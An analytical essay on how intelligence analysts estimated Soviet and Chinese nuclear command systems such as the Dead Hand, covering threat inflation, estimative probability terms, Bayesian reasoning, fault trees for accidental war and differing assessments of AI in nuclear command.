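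This is one man's memory of an event 20 years earlier, but it is good evidence against the idea that the leadership was impatient for nuclear war. We can infer little from it about what Brezhnev would have done after a real warning, because a terrified leader might refuse to launch, hesitate until it was too late, or approve a pre-emptive strike if his generals convinced him that waiting meant destruction.

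Fear of this kind could also have made automation more attractive. The General Staff doubted that the Politburo could decide in time, and Hines suggests that the Dead Hand may have been one response to that doubt. A leader who could not bring himself to order a launch might still have agreed to switch on the system. This is speculation, but it shows that reluctance to use nuclear weapons is not evidence against an automatic trigger.

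The General Staff suppressed the study's results to protect morale. In later models, it assumed that some warheads would miss or fail to explode, which made a nuclear war look less catastrophic. An American spy who stole one of those models would have had a genuine document that made Soviet planners look more confident than their original calculations justified.

### How the analysts went wrong

The Soviet leadership was split over what its missiles were for, and Hines traces much of the trouble with Western estimates to the assumption that it was united. Grechko wanted as many missiles as possible and favoured using them early, while Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, wanted fewer that could survive an attack. At a meeting near Yalta in July 1969, the leaders could not choose between two new missiles, so they built both, but they accepted Keldysh's principle that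 the force should be able to strike second. Grechko tried to delay the decision by leaving his country house through the back door when an official came to collect his signature. He eventually signed, but held up work on stronger silos and mobile missiles for years.

Grechko therefore helped give the Soviet Union a large arsenal, while his opponents secured well-protected silos. Many Americans interpreted the combination as a long-term plan to fight and survive a nuclear war. Analysts who believed the leadership was united could also dismiss contrary Soviet statements as propaganda, so very little evidence could have changed their minds.

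The Soviet arms industry added to the confusion. A missile factory's director once asked Dmitry Ustinov, then defence minister, to take a few dozen more missiles. Ustinov asked what he would do with them, and the director replied, "how will we feed the workers?" Ustinov took them, although the army did not really need them. American analysts noticed that the Soviet Union had more missiles than silos and inferred that it was keeping a reserve to reload the silos in a long nuclear war.

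Andrew Marshall, who sponsored the study, doubted this part of it. If he was right, some of the surplus missiles did serve a military plan, and the analysts who saw one were less mistaken than Hines thought. His doubts do not affect the evidence about launch times and the 1972 exercise, because that evidence does not depend on the industry's influence.

Hines also complains that analysts in the early 1980s quoted Soviet statements from the 1950s and 1960s as current doctrine. Soviet leaders accepted the retaliatory-meeting strike in principle in 1969, for example, but their command system could not carry it out until 1979, and it was not among the formal launch options until at least 1981. An analyst who cited a 1970 statement as proof of the capability would have been nine years early. Elsewhere, though, Hines dates the capability to the mid-1970s. He accepts old quotations for one purpose,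 disproving a claim that Soviet leaders had *never* held some view.

Many of the disputes were really about American policy. Some strategists wanted the United States to prepare to fight a nuclear war as well as deter one, but did not want to say so in public, and found it safer to argue that the Soviet Union was already preparing. A senior strategist who had worked on the estimates admitted to Hines that frustration with American policy had influenced how enthusiastically he and others portrayed the Soviets as "war-fighters". Some linguists translated *voina*, the ordinary Russian word for war, as "war-fighting", so colleagues who knew no Russian thought the idea was Soviet.

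Usually without realising it, analysts also fitted their findings to what they thought their superiors expected. In the early 1980s Hines argued that the Soviet Union was improving its conventional forces so it could win in Europe without nuclear weapons. He and his colleagues spent four months briefing NATO commanders, often for hours at a time. When the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for the same briefing, intelligence managers cut it to 12 minutes and told Hines to answer questions with "yes" or "no" where possible. The chairman said afterwards that he did not understand why NATO's commander was so excited.

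Hines took one side in that quarrel and describes his opponents as often barely qualified, so his account needs some caution. But he also admits that he overstated Soviet generals' readiness to attack with conventional weapons while arguing against the view that they would use nuclear weapons almost casually. He later heard other people use his arguments to portray the generals as reckless warmongers.

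### Team B

The best-known dispute about mirror imaging began in 1976, when the CIA director gave outside experts access to secret intelligence and asked them for a rival estimate of Soviet strategy. The group, known as Team B, concluded that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. As Hines recounts, Team B called mirror imaging perhaps the gravest cause of error in the official estimates, because CIA analysts had supposedly assumed that Soviet leaders shared American ideas about deterrence.

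Hines turns the accusation of mirror imaging back on people who agreed with Team B. He thinks they were the worst offenders, because the Soviet strategy they described contained virtually everything they thought American strategy lacked. This is a different kind of projection, in which they attributed to Moscow the policy they wanted for Washington. His reading is plausible, and the strategist's admission supports it, but it cannot settle who was right about the Soviet Union, because an analyst with a strong motive to believe something may still have good evidence for it.

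Team B acknowledged in its report that its work was flawed because twelve weeks was not enough time. It also thanked Marshall for briefing its members, so he had a small part in the dispute nearly 20 years before he received Hines's study of it. That involvement is relevant when weighing his reservations.

Its defenders value its criticisms more than its conclusion. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat and with exposing faults such as mirror imaging, rivalry between agencies and the habit of examining each weapon in isolation. Hines made several similar criticisms but reached nearly the opposite view of Soviet intentions, so good advice about avoiding bias evidently doesn't guarantee a sound estimate.

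### Bombers, missiles and tunnels

Errors about numbers are easier to measure than errors about intentions. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter published by the CIA, compares early Cold War estimates with later knowledge. Between 1955 and 1957, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 700 to 800 heavy bombers, but it never had more than 150, plus about 50 used as tankers. In December 1957, a national estimate forecast up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but the actual number was four.

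Missing evidence played a large part in threat inflation. Soviet engineers almost stopped testing their intercontinental missile for a long period in 1958 and 1959. The US Air Force thought this meant the missile worked and was being deployed, while the CIA, the Army and the Navy suspected unsolved problems. The missile did have problems, but the CIA still forecast far too many missiles. Satellite photographs resolved the dispute in 1961.

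The Air Force stood to gain most from a race in bombers and missiles, and it gave the highest missile forecasts. Self-interest probably influenced those forecasts, but the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money and so had a reason to give low ones. Their lower forecasts turned out to be nearly right, but no one could have known that in advance from their motives alone.

A much later American estimate overstated China's arsenal. In 2011 Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official teaching at Georgetown University, drew on his students' study of China's missile tunnels to suggest that the country might have as many as 3,000 warheads. Most outside estimates at the time were in the low hundreds. Hans Kristensen objected that China had too little bomb material and too few missiles for such an arsenal. At about 4 kilograms of plutonium per warhead, 3,000 warheads would need 12 tonnes,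 and outside experts thought China had made about two. Gregory Kulacki traced the high figure to online posts from the 1990s.

Karber replied that neither he nor his critics knew how many weapons China had. This was true, but some numbers were still more plausible than others, because a country's plutonium supply limits how many warheads it can build, even in secret. The length of a country's tunnels is weak evidence of how many warheads it has, since tunnels can protect a few missiles or many. Even after years of rapid growth, the 2026 estimate of about 620 warheads is only a fifth of Karber's upper figure.

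### Real systems that analysts missed

Critics of inflated estimates sometimes overlook cases where the West underestimated the Soviet Union. Garthoff also lists estimates from the 1950s that were too low, including those for the size of the Soviet army, the medium bomber force and the uranium supply. A retired missile-force general told Hines that the Soviet Union had hidden two early mobile missile projects so well that NATO never gave them names. Danilevich described one General Staff plan to answer a limited attack with six missiles against targets in Europe and two against the United States, although American officials tended to think that Moscow had no plans for limited nuclear strikes.

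American intelligence tracked both missiles in the November 1984 test of Perimeter, a Soviet nuclear command system, but apparently did not recognise their purpose. Reports of a Chinese parasitic satellite were false, but China later carried out a successful antisatellite test. An analyst who dismissed every alarming claim as inflation would have missed some real programmes.

### Inflation and prudent planning

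According to Garthoff, American estimators often favoured the worst plausible case because they thought an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only lead to more defence than necessary. Nobody directly asked whether policy should be based on the most likely threat or the most dangerous one, so estimates mixed the two.

Planners can prepare for a threat without believing it is likely. Suppose they put the chance that an adversary has an automatic trigger at 5%. On an invented scale of losses, a precaution counts as 1 and the disaster it would prevent counts as 100. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 5, so the precaution is worthwhile even though the trigger probably does not exist. The planners can adopt it and still report 5%. An analyst who reports 50% to get the precaution approved is inflating the threat.

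Analysts who openly plan for the worst will usually estimate too high, so a high estimate that proves wrong is not enough to show inflation. Two better tests are whether the estimate gave the most likely figure beside the worst one, and whether it fell when better evidence arrived. The forecasts of Soviet missile numbers passed the second test, because analysts lowered them in 1961 after seeing satellite photographs. The claim that Moscow planned to fight and win a nuclear war did worse, since its supporters could explain away any Soviet statement that contradicted it.

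Overestimating a threat as a precaution can also be dangerous. Garthoff observes that American estimators treated Soviet plans as fixed, although the forces the United States built in response to their estimates could influence Soviet decisions. A government that mistook a rival's faster launch procedures for preparation for a first strike might speed up its own, and the rival could then make the same mistake.

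It is also sometimes unclear whether overestimating or underestimating a threat is the more cautious error. Hines thinks that Americans who insisted that any nuclear strike would bring a massive Soviet reply may have made the Soviet deterrent more convincing. An exaggerated belief in an automatic trigger could similarly discourage an attack on Moscow, but it could also persuade another government to build its own.

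## Estimative words and structured methods of inference

Two planners who both call an automatic trigger "possible" might never notice that one means a 5% chance and the other 50% unless they state the numbers. Intelligence agencies have tried for decades to give such words fixed meanings and to find methods of combining evidence that depend less on the analyst's habits.

### From Kent's percentages to Directive 203

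Sherman Kent, a historian who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, ran into the problem in 1951, when his office called an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, much higher than the official had assumed. He then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording, and their odds ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

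In *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay for a classified CIA journal, Kent (1964) argued that words such as "almost certainly" should stand for definite odds. He began with an officer's briefing on aerial photographs. The officer reports that there is a new airfield, that it is "almost certainly" military, and that the country might turn it into a staging base for its strategic forces. The photographs show the airfield, but the other two statements are judgments, one about what the airfield is now and one about what a government may choose to do with it. Similarly, a satellite can show the hatch of a Chinese silo, but whether there is a missile under it and whether China would launch on warning are matters of judgment.

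Kent proposed that "almost certain" should mean 93%, give or take 6, and "probable" 75%, give or take 12. His table is still in use, for example in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023), a paper on programming machines to make ethical choices. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with printing percentages in two of its main product lines, but American agencies mostly kept using words.

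The current American rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies. The directive gives analysts two sets of terms for seven bands of probability.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
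| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Two later amendments deal with an ombudsman and annual training. A copy of ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* from July 2026 still lists the directive, and no replacement seems to have appeared. "Possible" has no assigned probability range, so an analyst who writes that a trigger is possible tells the reader only that its probability is not zero.

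It is unclear how closely analysts follow the table. A former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief recalls that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written or edited used it. The analyst also objects that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. This objection seems overstated, since "likely" covers 25 points. But if analysts mostly write "likely" out of habit, a reader who looks the word up in the table will find a range the writer may never have considered.

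### Probability and confidence

Probability is how likely something is to be true, while confidence is how good the grounds for that estimate are. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduces the explanatory note that American agencies attach to their estimates, in which "high confidence" generally means good information from several sources.

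Suppose two analysts each put the chance that a particular silo holds a missile at 60%. The first has records of 50 similar silos, of which 30 held missiles, and the second has only a single informant's word. If the next similar silo turns out to be empty, the first analyst's figure falls to about 59%. If another informant contradicts the original one, the second analyst's figure might drop well below half. A government ought therefore to be much more reluctant to base a policy on the second analyst's estimate.

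Readers easily confuse confidence with likelihood, because "we have high confidence" sounds like "very likely". Directive 203 therefore forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Agencies have also used confidence language without explaining it. The National Intelligence University cites the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, the flawed analysis that preceded the 2003 war, as one example. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring checks on whether analysts expressed their uncertainty properly.

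### How readers understand the words

Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, an article in the CIA's journal. They broadly agreed about "probable" and a few equivalents, but disagreed widely about other expressions. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely* (2022), a study of French, German and English speakers, reviews similar findings, including a survey in which 23 intelligence officers assigned different numbers to words common in their own reports. It also describes a comparison in which German accountants assigned significantly lower values than American accountants did to the probability words in international accounting standards. So translating a Russian officer's "probably" with its dictionary equivalent may still change the odds he meant.

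Putting a numerical range beside an estimative word helps readers interpret it as intended more than a separate table of definitions does. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal Probabilities*, gave 924 people statements containing the Directive 203 terms and asked what numbers they took them to mean. Without guidance, the answers matched the directive 32% of the time on average, and letting people open the full table or hover over the word for a definition made no substantial difference. When the range appeared in brackets beside the word, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", the answers still matched only 66% of the time.

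One remedy is to define estimative words by the numbers that people already attach to them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built word lists this way and found that readers understood them better than the official American and British lists.

### Two judgments in one sentence

The Pentagon's 2025 report on China states that more than 100 silos are "likely" loaded and that the missiles in them are "very likely" meant for an early-warning counterstrike. Neither its preface nor its nuclear section gives percentages for these words. The nuclear section also alternates between "probably" and "likely". Directive 203 gives the two words the same meaning but places them in different sets of terms, and it requires analysts who mix the sets to add a note saying so, which the nuclear section lacks. The report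 doesn't break the rules, because the directive binds the intelligence agencies rather than the defense secretary's office, which publishes the report, but readers have no firm basis for converting its words into numbers.

If the writers did have the bands in mind, the arithmetic is simple. The silos are loaded with a probability of 55–80%. If they are, the missiles are meant for an early-warning counterstrike with a probability of 80–95%. To find the chance that both statements are true, multiply the two low ends and the two high ends:

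0.55 × 0.80 = 0.44, and 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76.

The combined claim therefore has a probability of 44–76%. A reader who remembers only "very likely" would assume a probability above 80%, even though the combined claim could be slightly less likely than not. Each further claim lowers the range. If China could also "likely" get a warning to those silos in time to use them, the probability that all three claims were true would be 24–61%.

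The percentages can be multiplied if the second applies to cases in which the first statement is true, and the Pentagon's sentence seems to have that structure. "Likely" applies to the claim that China has loaded more than 100 silos, which would be false if the number were 95. Someone estimating whether China has loaded any of the silos should therefore start well above 55–80%, and someone estimating whether nearly all of them are full should start far below that range.

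### Bayes' rule and repeated reports

Multiplying along a chain combines several claims. Bayes' rule combines several pieces of evidence about one claim. It is the same calculation as for a single official boast, repeated for each independent item:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves.

Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% chance that a country's launch trigger is automatic, which is odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Three reports then arrive that describe it as automatic, and each is three times likelier to appear if it really is. (All these numbers are invented.)

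| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 3 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Three independent reports | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 6.75 | 87% |
| Three reports that repeat one source | 3 | 0.75 | 43% |
| A report equally likely either way | 1 | 0.25 | 20% |

An analyst who mistakes one source for three will be fairly sure of a claim that is still less likely than not to be true. Newspaper copies of the first report add no evidence, because other newspapers would repeat it whether or not it was right. The copies therefore have a likelihood ratio of about one, as Medvedev's threat does.

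Most real cases lie in between. A journalist may copy a story but also call a contact who partly confirms it. If the second and third reports each had a ratio of 1.5 instead of 3, the analyst would reach an estimate of 63%.

Witnesses may also fail to be independent even if they have never met. Two Soviet officials might each have mistaken an approved design for a working trigger, as Kataev probably did. An analyst who multiplied their likelihood ratios would then count the same mistake twice.

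### A matrix for the Dead Hand

Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, devised analysis of competing hypotheses to compare explanations without likelihood ratios, which few analysts want to invent for evidence such as a retired general's memory. The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then judges whether each item fits each hypothesis. An item that fits them all doesn't help the analyst choose. The analyst provisionally prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence *against* it, on the theory that people give too much weight to evidence for what they already believe. Finally, the analyst checks how far the result depends on a few items and lists what future evidence would change it.

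Three hypotheses about the Dead Hand are that it was never deployed, that it is deployed but normally off, and that a crew always decides. The first and third overlap, because without an automatic trigger a crew would have to decide anyway, so the matrix below uses narrower definitions. "Never deployed" means no equipment can launch without a crew. "Normally off" means leaders can switch on such equipment in a crisis, and it will then launch by itself. "Crew always decides" means the equipment may have an automatic mode, but standing orders always keep a person in charge.

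| Evidence | Never deployed | Deployed, normally off | Crew always decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korobushin and Kataev described a launch with nobody pressing a button | Against | Fits | Against |
| Surikov and Danilevich said that the trigger was rejected | Fits | Against | Partly fits |
| Yarynich said that people in a bunker decide | Fits | Against | Fits |
| Belyakov complained in 1985 that a proposal for automatic retaliation was being neglected | Fits | Against | Fits |
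| The Soviet Union tested a command missile in November 1984 | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Khalin wrote that an upgraded command post has an automatic mode | Against | Fits | Fits |

"Crew always decides" fits the evidence best, with one item against it and another that only partly fits. "Never deployed" has two items against it, and "normally off" has three. The missile test, the best-observed event in the table, does not affect the result.

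That ranking is fragile because without Khalin's sentence, "never deployed" would have only one item against it and would move slightly ahead. The ranking also mixes periods. "Never" has to be true of every year, so a single modern command post can refute it, whereas Belyakov's complaint counts against a trigger only up to 1985. An analyst who asked separately about 1985 and 2026 would need two matrices, and the 2026 one would be nearly empty.

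The method also discards information that Bayes' rule would use. If a report had a 90% chance of appearing under one hypothesis and a 30% chance under another, most analysts would write "fits" in both columns. But the likelihood ratio is three, and three such independent reports moved the analyst above from 20% to 87%.

### Whether the method improves judgment

The experiments on analysis of competing hypotheses are mostly discouraging. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) reported the best early result, from an experiment that gave professionals a complicated case. The method reduced the tendency to favour an initial belief, but only among people with no experience of intelligence analysis, even though it was designed for intelligence analysts.

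*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses on a problem with a calculable answer. Analysts judged which of four invented tribes a person belonged to, given how common various traits were in each. Those trained in the method were better at recognising which information was useful, but the untrained group gave slightly more accurate probabilities. *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) studied the written work of 50 analysts. Those trained in the method did not follow all its steps, the evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent. The two papers probably describe the same experiment, so they should count as roughly one negative result.

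A further test, in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020), is harder to dismiss because it included a rival method. Some participants used Heuer's method and others worked through Bayes' rule step by step. Neither technique improved accuracy or helped people deal with pieces of evidence that depended on one another, which is the problem of the three reports, so an analyst who knows Bayes' rule can still double count.

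Simple statistics applied afterwards did much better. In the 2018 experiment, the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. Agencies could easily do the same, but averaging cannot remove a mistake that all the analysts share, such as one they picked up from the same mistranslated interview.

None of these experiments resembled the Dead Hand question very closely. The tribes problem had no witnesses with motives to lie and no documents missing from an archive. The method may still be worth using to show how a conclusion was reached, since anyone who distrusts Khalin can cross out his row and see whether the conclusion changes. This benefit is more modest than better judgment, and the experiments aren't evidence against it.

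### Fault trees for accidental nuclear war

A fault tree is a way to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened. An engineer starts with the accident and works backwards through the failures that could cause it, multiplying the probabilities of failures that must all occur and adding the rates of those that could each cause it alone. Hellman writes in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the technique can reveal paths to nuclear use that people might otherwise overlook, but that experience from nuclear power and spaceflight is hard to transfer to deterrence.

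Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built such a tree for a war in which the United States or Russia launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack. False alarms enter at the bottom of the tree, and some reach national leaders, who then launch or hold back. The model drew random values for the uncertain inputs 10,000 times to find how widely the answer varied.

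| Input | Value used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis in a year | Most likely 2%, at most 6% | Between one and three crises in 50 years |
| Low-level false alarms in a year | 43 to 255 | American records for 1977–1983 |
| Chance that leaders launch on a serious false alarm in calm times | Low values likelier than high ones, averaging one in three | One case, a Norwegian research rocket in 1995 |
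| The same chance during a crisis | Anything from 0 to 100%, all equally likely | No cases |
| Russian warning procedures | Equivalent to American ones | Assumption |

The "one in three" comes from a standard way of estimating a probability from very few cases. Barrett and colleagues explain in the supplement to their article that they first treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated on the one time a leader had faced such an alarm and not launched. This gives the distribution *f*(*p*) = 2(1 − *p*), whose average is one third. The method is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but the result does not show that Russian presidents would start a nuclear war after one in three serious false alarms.

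With these inputs, the median estimate was 0.9% a year and the mean 2%. The middle 90% of results ran from 0.02% to 7%, a 350-fold range. When the researchers assumed instead that leaders would never launch on a false alarm in calm times, the median fell by two thirds, to 0.3%. There is almost no evidence for or against that assumption.

History is a weak check on these numbers. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without such a war would justify rejecting only annual probabilities above about 8%. Even at 2% a year, the chance of no such war in that period would have been 47%. They also note that their median is close to the 1% a year that Hellman had estimated by a different method. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because they took their crisis figures from Hellman, and his estimate covered nuclear war from all causes.

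The comparisons are more useful than the totals. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed the other was doing so, the median would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year, because leaders would have more time to identify a false alarm. Moving only one side's submarines would lower it to 0.5%. Serious warnings also came far more often from ordinary false alarms than from nuclear terrorism, although the researchers call some of their terrorism inputs "somewhat arbitrary". But some comparisons follow almost directly from the assumptions. For example, the risk would roughly halve if both countries lowered their alert half the time, but the researchers had assumed that no false alarm could cause a launch while a country's alert was low.

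Barrett (2016) drew three more trees, without numbers, in *False Alarms, True Dangers*, a paper for the RAND Corporation. One is for the Dead Hand, by which he means Perimeter, with a human operator making the final decision. A mistaken launch requires that an operational system exists, Russian leaders perceive a crisis and switch it on, it registers a false attack, and the operator lets the launch proceed. For the system to register a false attack, there must be an apparent nuclear explosion near Moscow and a loss of communications at about the same time. Barrett considers terrorism and meteoroids as possible causes of the explosion. Worldwide, about eight asteroids a year explode with the force of at least a kiloton of TNT, and American satellites at first registered one over the Pacific in October 1990 as a possible nuclear event.

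A tree of this kind helps show how much the crew matters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that everything except the operator's decision has a one in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. An automatic trigger would launch every time. An operator who went along with the instruments half the time would halve the risk, while one who did so once in a hundred times would cut it to one in 10 million. Replacing the crew with an automatic trigger would therefore double the risk in the first case and multiply it by a hundred in the second. Nobody knows how often a real operator would go along with the instruments, and even Yarynich could not say what he would have done himself.

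The steps are not independent either. In Barrett's scenario, a crisis leads Russia to switch the system on and also overloads its communications, while cyberattacks increase. Multiplying the peacetime chance of a communications failure by the chance of a crisis would therefore underestimate the chance of both happening together.

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) set out 14 ways a nuclear war could begin and collected 60 historical incidents that might have led to one. Where there are too few incidents to count, experts can make forecasts instead. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) used expert forecasts partly to locate disagreements, and concluded that making nuclear alerts less likely is a neglected way to reduce the danger of all-out war.

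Separate trees can also hide a connection between two risks. Yarynich said Perimeter was meant to ease the pressure to launch on an uncertain warning. If it does, switching it on would raise the risk in the Dead Hand tree and lower it in the early-warning tree, but the early-warning tree has no branch for Perimeter. To judge whether Perimeter makes an accidental war more or less likely overall, an analyst would have to join the two trees and estimate how much it eases that pressure on a Russian president.

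## Why analysts reach different judgments of the risk

Analysts can disagree about what automated systems do and still agree about the danger, or the reverse. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, calls Perimeter a "killer nuclear robot". Yet Ford, who oversaw arms control policy at the US State Department in 2020, worries more about AI in conventional war, because he thinks Perimeter would act only when the world was already ending. Podvig denies that Perimeter, which has a crew, ever operated automatically, but he argues in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) that keeping a person in the loop guarantees very little.

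### Seven assessments compared

Few of the best-known assessments try to describe the launch machinery. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, brings together existing analysis for non-specialists. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, look for common ground between governments. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, mainly count warheads and launchers for SIPRI's yearbook. The table compares these three with Ford, Podvig, Shanahan and Saalman.

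| Assessment | What machines do in Russia | What machines do in China | Sources | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Perimeter would launch the remaining arsenal if sensors confirmed strikes and links to the General Staff failed | Nothing comparable | Names no witness or document for Perimeter | "Apparently" on its design, "as far as I know" on its current service |
| Podvig | An automatic capability has existed since the 1980s, but the command system has never operated in that mode | Outside his subject | Soviet documents, Yarynich's book, Khalin's publication | Confident about the Soviet period, and infers that the basics have not changed |
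| Shanahan | No evidence of any intention to put AI directly into NC3 | The same | US doctrine and published research | Firm about the present, but expects the chance to grow without agreements |
| CNAS | Russia wants more AI in its armed forces | So does China | Existing studies | Firm, but about armed forces in general |
| Su and colleagues | The Soviet Oko warning system was partly automated, and Russian experts favour human control | China is building a network of sensors, with no direct link yet between AI and launch on warning | Official statements, policy documents, scholarship | Cautious, with phrases such as "thought to be" |
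| Saalman | Not covered | AI is in some radars and would help the missile force to sift warning data | Official papers, technical journals, media and industry reports | Firmer in the summary than in the chapters |
| Kristensen and Korda | AI contributes to many NC3 systems worldwide, presumably in support roles | The same, with early warning still under development | An American study and Saalman's survey | "Clear" that AI is present, "assumed" where |

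The three SIPRI rows are less independent than they look. Saalman co-wrote Su and colleagues' report, and that report and Saalman's own survey draw on the same American study of Chinese nuclear command. Kristensen and Korda cite the survey for their assumption that AI stays in support roles, but the survey does not cover Russia and leaves the extent of human control in China unclear.

### Where the differences come from

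Some of the disagreement about Perimeter is only about wording. *Strangelove redux* (2019), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls it "semiautomated". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Pairing AI and Nukes Will Lead Our Autonomous Doomsday* describes it as nearly automatic, with duty officers making the decision. An article in War on the Rocks describes a system that automatically transfers launch authority to a lower-level official. All three descriptions fit Yarynich's recollection of Perimeter, in which equipment transfers the authority and people use it. Ford's description does not fit, because he mentions nobody who could refuse, and whether Perimeter has a crew is a question of fact rather than wording.

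Ford and Shanahan also seem to contradict each other. One describes a nuclear robot in service, while the other sees no sign that any state intends to put AI into its launch chain. Both can be right if Perimeter runs on sensors, timers and relays that few people would now call AI.

Other differences depend on which witness an analyst trusts. Ford's version resembles what Korobushin told Hines, but adds Blair's check for contact with the General Staff. Podvig relies heavily on Yarynich and on Belyakov's 1985 complaint. Analysts can also describe the system differently when they cite the same book. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) cite David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* when they say that Perimeter became "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership gave the order, and they do not mention the duty officers. CFR cites the same book but emphasizes the duty officers'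 role. Lowther and McGiffin also repeat General Yesin's remark that Perimeter was working and improved, but leave out his complaint that it would have few missiles left to launch.

A lack of public evidence causes a different kind of disagreement. Kristensen and Korda acknowledge that every nuclear state keeps its NC3 highly secret, then assume that AI has no part in launch authority, targeting or crisis advice. This is a reasonable working assumption, but they also give it as their reason for not covering AI in detail. If other researchers did the same, the resulting lack of published findings could be mistaken for evidence that the assumption is correct.

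AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) makes more of a similar silence. It cites a study of over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This would be strong evidence if China advertised such projects. Suppose instead that China had three of them and that each had a 5% chance of appearing in public. The chance of finding none would be 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, compared with 100% if no projects existed. An analyst who began with a 20% belief in the projects should lower it only to about 18%. (The 5% is invented, but a much higher figure seems unlikely for nuclear command.)

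Analysts of China's hardware usually have difficulty inferring intention from capability. Su and colleagues quote Yang Chengjun, a retired colonel of the missile force, who wrote in 2020 that China could react within a few minutes and retaliate before enemy warheads landed. Taken literally, his claim means that China had this capability years before the Pentagon judged that it had "probably made progress" towards one. Kristensen and Korda still describe the warning system as under development. Yang was objecting to online speculation about nuclear weapons, so he may have wanted to reassure readers that the existing force was good enough.

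Analysts who agree about the equipment still have to judge its purpose. The Pentagon links China's loaded silos to an early-warning counterstrike. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China may have up to 34 warheads deployed with its forces. They think the deployment's apparent purpose is to strengthen China's ability to strike second once early warning is ready. Both views could be right, and neither indicates whether a person would give the launch order.

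Analysts also differ over which mistake would be worse. Shanahan sees no evidence of AI in the launch chain but still recommends extreme caution, because a compounding failure could be catastrophic. AI Frontiers objects to worrying about the wrong thing, and complains that millions of dollars in grants have gone to research on machines that start nuclear wars. Analysts could disagree this way even if their estimates of what Russia and China have built were identical.

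### Frightened states and controlling leaders

The main substantive dispute is over which governments would let a machine launch nuclear weapons. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argue that countries may be more likely to use risky forms of automation when they fear for their second strike, the weapons that would survive an attack and let them retaliate. A government that expects to lose its leaders and most of its missiles within half an hour has more to gain from a system that can launch without those leaders. If it trusted its submarines to survive, it could wait for somebody to decide.

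Su and colleagues apply similar reasoning to states with smaller or less advanced arsenals. Their most vivid example is Pakistan. In May 2025 India fired a BrahMos cruise missile at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres, and an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. This is good evidence of pressure to speed up, but it doesn't show that Pakistan has automated anything.

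AI Frontiers, by contrast, argues that no political leader would surrender the most important decision of their life to a machine, and that authoritarian leaders are "even less inclined" to hand decisions to anyone or anything else. Its main example is China's "Chairman Responsibility System", under which only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. Ford also expects leaders to refuse, although he would not rule out North Korea as an exception.

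A remark by Chris McGuire, formerly the US State Department's lead expert on nuclear arms control with Russia, complicates this argument. In *Nukes and AI*, an episode of the ChinaTalk podcast, he said that Russia is the only country with an automated decision system, and that it has one because its leaders don't trust their people to use the weapons. If he is right, leaders who want control could prefer a machine because it cannot disobey.

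I think the argument from control works well only for situations in which the leader is still alive. A leader planning for his own death has to choose in advance whether to leave the decision to a machine, leave it to a subordinate, or forgo retaliation. If he fears his generals, he might like the subordinate option least.

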